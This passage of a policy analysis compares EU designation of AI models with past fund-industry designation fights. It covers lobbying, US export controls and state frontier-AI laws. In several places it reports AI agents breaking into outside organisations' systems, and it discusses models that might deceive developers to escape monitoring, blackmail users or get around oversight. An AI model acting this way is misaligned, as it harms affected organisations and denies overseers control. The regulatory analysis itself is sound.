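| Many authorities had to agree | The Commission decides alone | Mostly the Commission |
| The firms held the data | They still do, but officials can demand it | Developers, for now |
| No large manager had failed | Leading models have broken into other organisations' systems | The Commission, but only for leading models |
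| The firms could say they were a different kind of business | The law is about their business, though they can dispute individual cases | Mostly the Commission |

### The law and the duties already exist

Asset managers only had to persuade regulators to abandon a plan they were still drafting, whereas a developer that wants to remove the Commission's power to designate has to persuade the EU's legislators to amend the AI Act, which has been law since 2024.

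The method is less settled for models below the computing threshold. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six reports on questions such as how to categorise models and how to use a model's reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Officials could use such studies to help justify a decision, but a provider could also quote them to contest it.

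The duties that follow designation are much clearer for AI providers than they were for the fund industry. Their details can still be disputed, since the European Commission needed a whole report to interpret the code of practice's commitment on responsibility for systemic risk, but no provider can claim not to know what designation would lead to.

Known duties also change which developers have a reason to resist designation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost certainly have these duties already for their leading models, so designating one more model would add comparatively little to their obligations. A smaller developer whose only important model is below the threshold would have much more reason to resist, but probably a much smaller lobbying budget.

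### One authority decides

Asset managers had an ally in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sat on the American council that would have designated them. No European regulator has offered to take over responsibility for general-purpose models from the AI Office, and the EU expanded the office's enforcement role in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Some national governments have supported AI developers, but those governments have no vote on designation.

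Giving the decision to one body also lets companies concentrate their lobbying on it. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU, so a decision about an American model could become part of an argument about tariffs. The credit union regulator whom BlackRock visited in 2013 had only one vote out of ten and no responsibility for trade.

### Developers still hold the facts

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

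The EU's AI Office can do more about this than the Financial Stability Board (FSB) could. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

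Officials can also hear about a model from other people. 高 lists three channels the Commission has opened: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build on someone else's model, and one for whistleblowers. The FSB's drafts included no similar channels.

The developers' advantage therefore mainly gives them more time. It is greatest for models below the computing threshold, because officials must suspect a problem before they know what to ask.

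### Something has already gone wrong

BlackRock could point to managers that had lost tens of billions of dollars of client money without harming markets. AI developers have a less reassuring record. Besides the OpenAI incident, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in the summer of 2026, Euronews reported.

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers "to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

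These incidents are good evidence for regulating the most capable models, most of which the computing threshold should already cover. They are much weaker evidence for designating an ordinary model with many users, which is the sort of case that needs judgment. No such model is publicly known to have caused comparable harm, so its provider could still use the asset managers' argument. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents even for the leading models.

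### A different kind of business

BlackRock's argument that it was not a bank succeeded because the FSB had borrowed its approach from banking. An AI developer cannot similarly object that rules written for AI models were designed for a different industry.

Developers tried something similar before the EU's AI rules were final. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose models were not inherently high-risk, and that the danger depended on how customers used them. Proposals to regulate uses of AI instead of developers still rely on that argument.

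Under the present Act, a provider can argue only its own case. It might say that a model is still a research prototype, or is popular but not especially capable. If the Commission agreed, only that model would escape designation, whereas the whole asset management industry benefited when regulators accepted that asset managers were unlike banks.

### What lobbying has achieved in Europe

In Europe since 2023, the one serious attempt to remove binding rules for general-purpose AI models failed, but a campaign to delay a different set of rules succeeded.

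#### The fight over foundation models, 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on all "foundation models", then the term for the large models behind chatbots. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. The developers Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany had lobbied against binding rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

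The three governments did not get what they wanted. The political agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, but it reserved the heaviest for those with systemic risk and set a computing threshold that probably no European model had crossed at the time. Mistral and Aleph Alpha therefore failed to prevent binding duties but avoided the most expensive ones, at least for a while. Parliament's negotiators also wanted a deal before the 2024 elections, so it is hard to say how much the companies influenced the compromise.

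#### The code of practice, 2025

The AI Office had to have a code ready by 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July, after months of argument over the drafts. The US government also objected to the code that spring.

Meta then refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta's refusal had little legal effect because the code is voluntary and the Act still binds the company.

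#### The digital omnibus, 2025–2026

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU AI Act. The European Commission publicly ruled out a pause, but on 19 November it proposed a delay as part of a package of changes called the digital omnibus.

The companies' concern about the timetable was reasonable. The technical standards they needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready, which also worried national governments, according to Cooley. Legislators reached a deal on 6 May 2026 (A&O Shearman, *AI Omnibus approaches the finish line*, 2026), and the changes took effect in late July.

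The omnibus mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for stand-alone systems now apply from December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and the rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028, a delay of a year. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

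The omnibus was a missed opportunity for opponents of designation. The EU had reopened the Act and companies were pressing for relief, but the power to designate models by judgment did not change. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act kept its fundamental approach. The companies that gained most build or use high-risk systems, and many of them do not train large models.

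#### American trade pressure

In February 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. On 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that the EU should change its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. In December the US trade representative's office threatened to restrict European service companies and named several, including Mistral.

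Most of this pressure concerned the EU's laws on online platforms and competition. The Commission had been working on the omnibus for months before Lutnick spoke, so his demand can't have prompted it, though earlier threats may have influenced it. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers include evaluating models before release.

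American pressure has therefore not removed the Commission's power to designate models. It might still affect whether the Commission uses that power, because the Commission has wide discretion over models below the threshold and could quietly decide that a particular case was not worth a trade dispute. An asset manager in 2015 had no ally with comparable leverage over the FSB.

### Money in American elections

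Developers and their investors have spent far more openly in the United States. Their main vehicle is Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours rapid AI development and light regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the groups put their total at more than $140 million.

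But the industry was also funding opposing sides. By late June, groups that describe themselves as "pro-innovation" had spent $22 million on the 2026 elections, while "pro-safety" groups, which want more regulation, had spent nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine places OpenAI on the first side and Anthropic on the second. BlackRock, Fidelity and Vanguard, by contrast, all opposed designation.

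Fox News reported that Leading the Future claimed victories in primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. But a candidate's victory is weak evidence of influence, because a group can choose to support people who were likely to win anyway. Fortune looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return. In mid-July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, though much of the money was still unspent.

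The industry came closer to getting what it wanted from the White House. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to override or penalise state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, though DWT (2025), a law firm, expected states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out. But six months later his administration forced an American developer to withdraw its best models.

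### The June 2026 export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another order, which set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. The order did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a licensing requirement that had no plausible basis in statute.

Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

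The government was concerned that a way around Fable's safeguards might help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws in a demonstration it had seen were minor, and that other public models could find them too. On 26 June a second letter let selected organisations use Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

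Lutnick used a type of private letter that the department normally sends to exporters about particular foreign customers, for example to stop a chip company from supplying a military laboratory. This was not designation, because he did not find that Anthropic or its models belonged to a category with continuing duties.

The directive's legal basis was disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

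The process was also very short. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. By contrast, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) studied BlackRock and Fidelity for about nine months and designated neither.

OpenAI complied without receiving a letter. On 26 June it confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), the company said this should not become "the long-term default". Kessler later told the committee that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignored the voluntary route.

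The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary system of approval. The Center for American Progress, from a quite different political camp, reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which reports that officials finished the "voluntary framework" in August but declined to publish it.

The episode is strong evidence that a government can act against AI developers despite their influence. It is weaker evidence that officials can keep such measures in place, since these controls lasted less than three weeks. It also suggests that developers could regret defeating a formal procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might be left with only one-off private orders.

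### Developers who want rules

Anthropic said in response to the directive that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this action did not meet that standard. In 2025 it had also endorsed SB 53, a California law that places extra duties on large developers of the most advanced models.

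The fund industry also supported some rules, as long as they covered products and came from the SEC. Anthropic's position is different because it supported SB 53, which applies to developers themselves. But SB 53 identifies them mainly by computing power and revenue, and a company can support a numeric test without supporting a rule that lets officials designate, at their discretion, a model that falls below the thresholds.

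A large developer may also have commercial reasons to favour such rules, since it can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor. That doesn't make the rules bad, but it does make a company's general support for regulation a poor guide to what it would do if the Commission used its judgment to designate one of the company's models.

### Four kinds of defeat

The Commission could lose its power to designate models by judgment, or lose the benefit of it, in four ways.

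#### Repeal

Legislators could delete the power, but this looks unlikely in the next few years. The Commission would have to propose it, and Parliament and the national governments would have to agree. They have just spent eight months amending the Act without changing this power, and the incidents of summer 2026 have made it harder to argue that the rules are unnecessary.

#### Narrowing

The Commission could narrow the designation power without a new law, because the Act lets it revise both the computing threshold and the criteria for judgment. For example, it could require evidence of exceptional capabilities as well as many users. Narrowing the power is more plausible than repealing it because companies could present the change as a technical clarification.

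If the Commission raised the computing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, the Act would no longer presume that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations posed systemic risk. If the model was also some way behind the best available, officials would have to make the case for designating it. The Commission would still have the power to designate models using its own judgment, but it would have to rely on that power for many more of them.

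#### A court ruling

MetLife escaped designation by suing, and an AI developer could try the same. Two recent American cases suggest that the result would depend on how officials made the decision. Both began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by treating the company as a supply-chain risk.

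In August 2026 District Judge Rita Lin ruled that one such designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after supposedly concluding that it was dangerous, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate decision, under a different law, to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had ample support for its conclusion and had given Anthropic notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond, while the third dissented. The technology trade association CCIA called the ruling troubling for government contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Both cases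 concern what the government buys, so they are only a rough guide to rules for the whole market.

European precedents favour the Commission somewhat more. Under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, the Commission designated TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected the company's challenge in 2024. But ByteDance had met that law's numeric thresholds. A developer designated for the "equivalent impact" of an ordinary model would have a stronger case, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities. A court could then limit the designation power to very capable models, though only after the Commission had used it.

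#### Non-use

For the next year or two at least, the Commission will most likely not use the power, so developers would not need to win a vote or a lawsuit to avoid designation. The Act sets no deadline for designating a model below the threshold, and the AI Office has a small staff and more urgent work on leading models. Its scientific panel was still working out the scope of its first projects in late November 2026, according to the European Commission. In Washington, the FSOC similarly selected no company to consider after making designation easier in 2023.

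The best evidence against this prediction also comes from the Digital Markets Act. In April 2024, less than eight months after opening an investigation, the Commission designated Apple's iPad operating system even though it did not meet the law's numeric thresholds. EU officials are evidently willing to use judgment against a very large American company when they have identified a specific product and committed to investigating it.

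Leaving the designation power unused would not always be a defeat. If the computing threshold and the capability test catch every dangerous model, the Commission has no reason to designate others. The threat of designation may also make companies more cooperative, as the threat of export controls seems to have done with OpenAI. Failing to use the power would be a defeat if officials had good evidence that a model below the threshold could cause widespread harm and still did nothing.

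### Developers might be right

A developer that resists designation is not necessarily putting the public at risk. Suppose the Commission wanted to designate the hypothetical model with 40,000 business users, and its provider showed that most of them could switch to another model within a day. The provider would have influenced the decision, but the Commission would still be right to drop the case.

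The June export controls show how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such a dispute. Anthropic said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capabilities that worried the government. If so, withdrawing only Anthropic's models would have sent users to equally risky ones, much as BlackRock had predicted that investors would move to rival funds. Kessler said the government had assessed the risks itself, and Mayer Brown thought the government's concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis. But the government did not publish the order or its evidence at the time.

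Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, and officials had an interest in defending a decision they had made quickly. Independent testers could have done much to settle the matter by giving several models the same task and publishing the results.

The Commission could do something similar when it decides whether to designate a model below the threshold. The AI Act does not require it to publish its reasons for leaving a model off the systemic-risk list. Without those reasons, the public cannot tell whether a provider had a good argument or the Commission gave in to pressure.

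## Whether rules on AI activities can replace designation

When financial regulators turned from firms to activities, they had specific ones in mind: borrowing, lending shares and repaying investors on demand. In AI, "activity" can mean using a system, for instance to screen job applicants, approve loans or diagnose patients. It can also mean developing one, which includes training a model, running it inside the company before release, and guarding its weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run a copy).

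For dangers that arise before customers have access to a model, rules on development can replace much of designation, but rules on use can't. California already has some development rules in force, but most apply only to companies above fixed thresholds, so its legislature has decided in advance which companies carry extra duties.

### Uses, development, models and developers

A rule can also attach to a model or to the company behind it:

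| What the rule attaches to | Example | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| A use | Check a hiring system for bias before relying on it | The employer, and perhaps the company that sold the system |
| Development | Protect model weights against theft | Anyone who trains a model |
| A model | Test any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations | The model's provider |
| A developer | Appoint a chief risk officer if the company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | The company, whatever models it has |

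One law can combine several of these approaches. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate a law's trigger, which determines whom it covers, from the duties it imposes. For example, a law could cover any company that has trained one very large model, then regulate how that company vets its staff.

Under designation by judgment, an official decides which companies to cover instead of applying an automatic trigger. A rule that replaces designation therefore has to cover the right companies without case-by-case decisions, and the duties it imposes have to fit the danger.

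### The case for regulating uses

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. If they failed to take care and such harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

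His veto message contains much of the argument for regulating uses, which has four premises:

1. The harm an AI system can do depends mainly on what people use it for. The same model can write a birthday poem or recommend which patients need surgery.
2. A model's size is a poor guide to its danger.
3. The organisation that uses a system knows the setting and can prevent the harm.
4. Rules on building models would slow down useful experiments.

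Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, relied on all of these except the third. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He preferred the many bills he had just signed, which addressed specific, known risks.

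The veto gives only limited support to rules on uses. If a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, that is a reason not to use a threshold based on computing power, but the state can regulate developers without one. Newsom also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which regulates developers and uses the same threshold as the vetoed bill, 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 endorses the principles of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a panel of academics published between the veto and the signing.

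The third premise is the most doubtful. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some dangerous tendencies, such as deception, may develop during training, and that users will generally have little ability to detect them. If a model might blackmail or defraud the business that uses it, a rule that makes the business responsible for preventing this puts the burden on the victim.

Supporters of use rules could reply that developers are users too. If an AI company used its own model to trade shares, a rule on automated trading would cover it like any other trader. This works well for trading, which financial regulators already watch, but less well for a model that helps to train its successor. A law could list AI research as a regulated use, but that would in effect be a rule on development.

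Rules on how AI is used can also be expensive to follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill under active consideration until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small firms, to write impact assessments for any AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and similar services. Read literally, the bill might have required one from a company that advertised a job on social media, because the platform's software decides who sees the advertisement.

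That objection applies more to loose drafting than to rules on use in general, since a law could cover only software that ranks or rejects applicants. But the burden would still fall on thousands of employers, many of whom know little about how their software works.

### The case for regulating the developer

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan begin their paper with the weaknesses of rules on models. Computing power used to be an attractive trigger for such rules because regulators could track the resources that large training runs needed and roughly predict how capable the resulting models would be (Caputo 2025). But Caputo saw growing evidence that progress no longer depended on ever larger initial training runs.

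OpenAI's o1, released the same month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, gave better answers when it had more time to work on a problem. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, though its training almost certainly used less computing power than the bill's threshold.

Computing power is also hard to count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for later training, and 10²⁵ to run an older model that writes practice material for the new one. Counting the practice material raises the total from 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below 10²⁶, to 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above it. SB 53 includes later training in the total but doesn't mention practice material or failed runs.

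A law could refer to dangerous capabilities directly, as the EU's AI Act partly does. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this gives developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, because finding one would bring new duties.

Their main argument is that some dangers don't come from any one model, so testing each model separately would miss them. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker one that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

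They argue that AI is more like banking than medicine. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it once. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. An AI service used by hundreds of millions of people is similar, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards.

One sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to revise this test less often than one based on models. Covered companies could report new capabilities at regular intervals, which would avoid arguments about whether a modified model counts as new.

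A developer might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Regulators could probably prevent this, because banking law already deals with the same tactic by counting companies under common control together, and so few firms spend this much on AI that an attempt would be obvious.

Dangerous models from smaller companies are a more serious problem. If a model well behind the best could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the leading companies would still pose special risks and need special rules. For the other models, they admit they "do not have any very good answer", though they suggest spending heavily on defences. Their reply justifies a rule for large developers, but not relying on that rule alone.

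### What legislators have enacted

Recent laws mix these approaches:

| Law | What brings a company or system under it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, such as screening job applicants | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Advanced capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Enforceable since August 2026 |
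| California's SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU therefore regulates both uses and models. The Commission can also use its judgment for models below the threshold, which California and New York cannot do.

#### California

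Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a less strict successor to SB 1047. Under the law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model that will exceed the computing threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

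A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and manages its own use of its models. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

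Most of these duties concern development, but whether they apply depends on a model's computing power and a company's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a similar mix as a sensible intermediate step.

#### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment changed the test for large developers from computing power to revenue.

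As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and help pay for the office. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A financial regulator will thus keep a public list of important AI developers, though no official will have judged any of them to be dangerous. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, when the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

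Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers will operate their leading models everywhere.

Congress might still override state AI laws. In June 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording might block state rules on developing AI but leave rules on its use in place.

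#### Selection without judgment

A fixed threshold covers a class of companies, so no official has to single one out. A developer can calculate whether SB 53 applies to it, and has no individual decision to lobby against or challenge in court.

Replacing designation with rules on activities moves the lobbying to an earlier stage, when the rules are being written. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents of SB 53 by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits and removing the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

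Fixed thresholds also leave gaps that officials can't fill. The hypothetical model with 40,000 business users in the EU reaches only about a sixteenth of California's threshold, and no Californian official could extend the rules to it, even with good evidence that it was dangerous.

### Four hard cases

#### Election advertising

Suppose a campaign group uses AI to make a video of a candidate saying something she never said. SB 53 wouldn't apply, because a misleading video doesn't meet its definition of a catastrophe. The natural remedy is a rule on use. Newsom's veto message listed deepfakes and threats to democracy among the subjects of other bills. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, and treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk.

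Outsiders can see a breach because an advertisement needs an audience. Journalists and rival campaigns can examine the video, although they may struggle to prove that it is artificial or identify who made it. A disclosure rule will miss anonymous groups abroad and videos that spread through private messages. In the United States, free speech protections also limit such rules, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds.

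Designating a developer would add little. Many models can produce such a video, so the group could simply use another one.

#### Help with a biological weapon

Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and someone willing to commit it won't obey a rule that requires an impact assessment. A rule on use can support a prosecution afterwards, but preventing the harm depends on the companies whose models might help someone make the weapon.

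SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to explain how they test for this danger and what they do about it. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk include adversarial testing. The developer is usually best placed to notice a breach, because it can monitor requests to models it runs on its own computers. But if it has published the weights, people can run the model privately, and a breach may go unnoticed.

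The advocacy group ARI objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it could comply with SB 53. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

The other gap is the small, specialised model that worried Newsom. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law. The European Commission could try to designate such a model, but it would have to learn about the danger in time.

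#### Stolen model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without the developer's knowledge. Rules for customers don't help, because the thief is not a customer. The useful rules are those on development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models.

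The reporting rules are narrow. In California and New York, the theft of a leading model's weights does not by itself count as a "critical safety incident" unless it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone had used the copy might have no duty under these provisions to tell the state, although that is when a warning would be most useful. When an incident qualifies, developers normally have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York.

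The developer's security team is the most likely to notice a theft, but it may miss a careful one. The frameworks also don't have to cover the theft of a training method, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a serious danger. A rival government with the method could train its own model without stealing any weights.

A designation regime could set stricter security standards for the few companies whose model weights are most worth stealing. But a statute could set the same standards for every company above a threshold, so the risk of theft is a reason for stronger duties more than for letting officials choose which companies they cover.

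#### An unreleased model doing research

Suppose a company uses a model only internally, with hundreds of copies writing code, running experiments and helping to train the next model. The usual lists of high-risk uses, which include hiring and lending, don't cover this work, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model before release.

SB 53 applies more clearly. A large developer's framework must cover extensive internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Under New York's version, the state must agree to any other schedule.

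The developer writes these summaries, and they are confidential. SB 53 protects employees who report problems, but the public cannot directly see what the model is doing. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help other states, though they would still depend on what the developer had disclosed.

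The incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face showed how much the reporting rules can miss. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, an omission Wiener called a mistake. The law's definitions may explain why, since loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a cyberattack only if it results from a catastrophic risk. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that is reportable only when it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

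California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pursued OpenAI anyway. He opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed the company in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A lawsuit can uncover what happened inside a company, but this one came after the break-in.

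SB 53's revenue threshold leaves another gap, because only developers above it have to publish frameworks and submit summaries of internal risks. A well-funded laboratory that kept its best model for research and sold nothing might have almost no revenue, so it would escape both duties even if its model was the most capable in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover that laboratory because it is based on research spending.

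Some people want a permanent body that knows the industry better. The Cato Institute points Congress to FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers and draws on the industry's expertise, as one example. An article in Lawfare says executive branch officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, and proposes that its rules bind every frontier developer. Such rules would be entity-based regulation without individual designation. For unreleased models, the organisation's value would depend on whether it could inspect laboratories itself.

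### Where the comparison with funds breaks down

The comparison with funds holds for harms that many organisations cause by doing similar things. If 5,000 employers each use software that wrongly rejects a few good applicants, the total harm may be large even though no single employer matters much. The bond funds of March 2020 were similar. In both cases, a rule for everyone who carries out the activity makes more sense than designating the largest organisations.

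The argument for replacing designation with rules on activities fails when the danger can arise inside one company. Nobody had shown how a single large fund with little debt could cause a crisis, but an AI laboratory could lose control of an unreleased model even if all its competitors were careful. The Hugging Face break-in shows that harm can begin this way, though not that it would reach the scale of a financial crisis. BlackRock's Aladdin software is a closer parallel to AI than its funds are, and regulators returned to designation to deal with it.

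A fund also has lenders, investors and a custodian, any of whom may notice trouble or limit what the fund does. The banks that lent to Archegos could have done so. A model used only within its developer's company has no customers who could report problems. The nearest equivalent to a lender is the company that rents computing power to the developer. SB 1047 would have given such companies duties too, but SB 53 places its safety duties on developers alone.

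Nobody could say in advance which risks from funds the activity rules would leave for designation, but some of the gaps that rules on AI activities would leave are already visible. Legislators could cover a laboratory with no revenue by measuring its research spending instead. A fixed test for a small, cheap model that unexpectedly proves dangerous would be much harder to write, so an official's power to judge would add the most in such cases.
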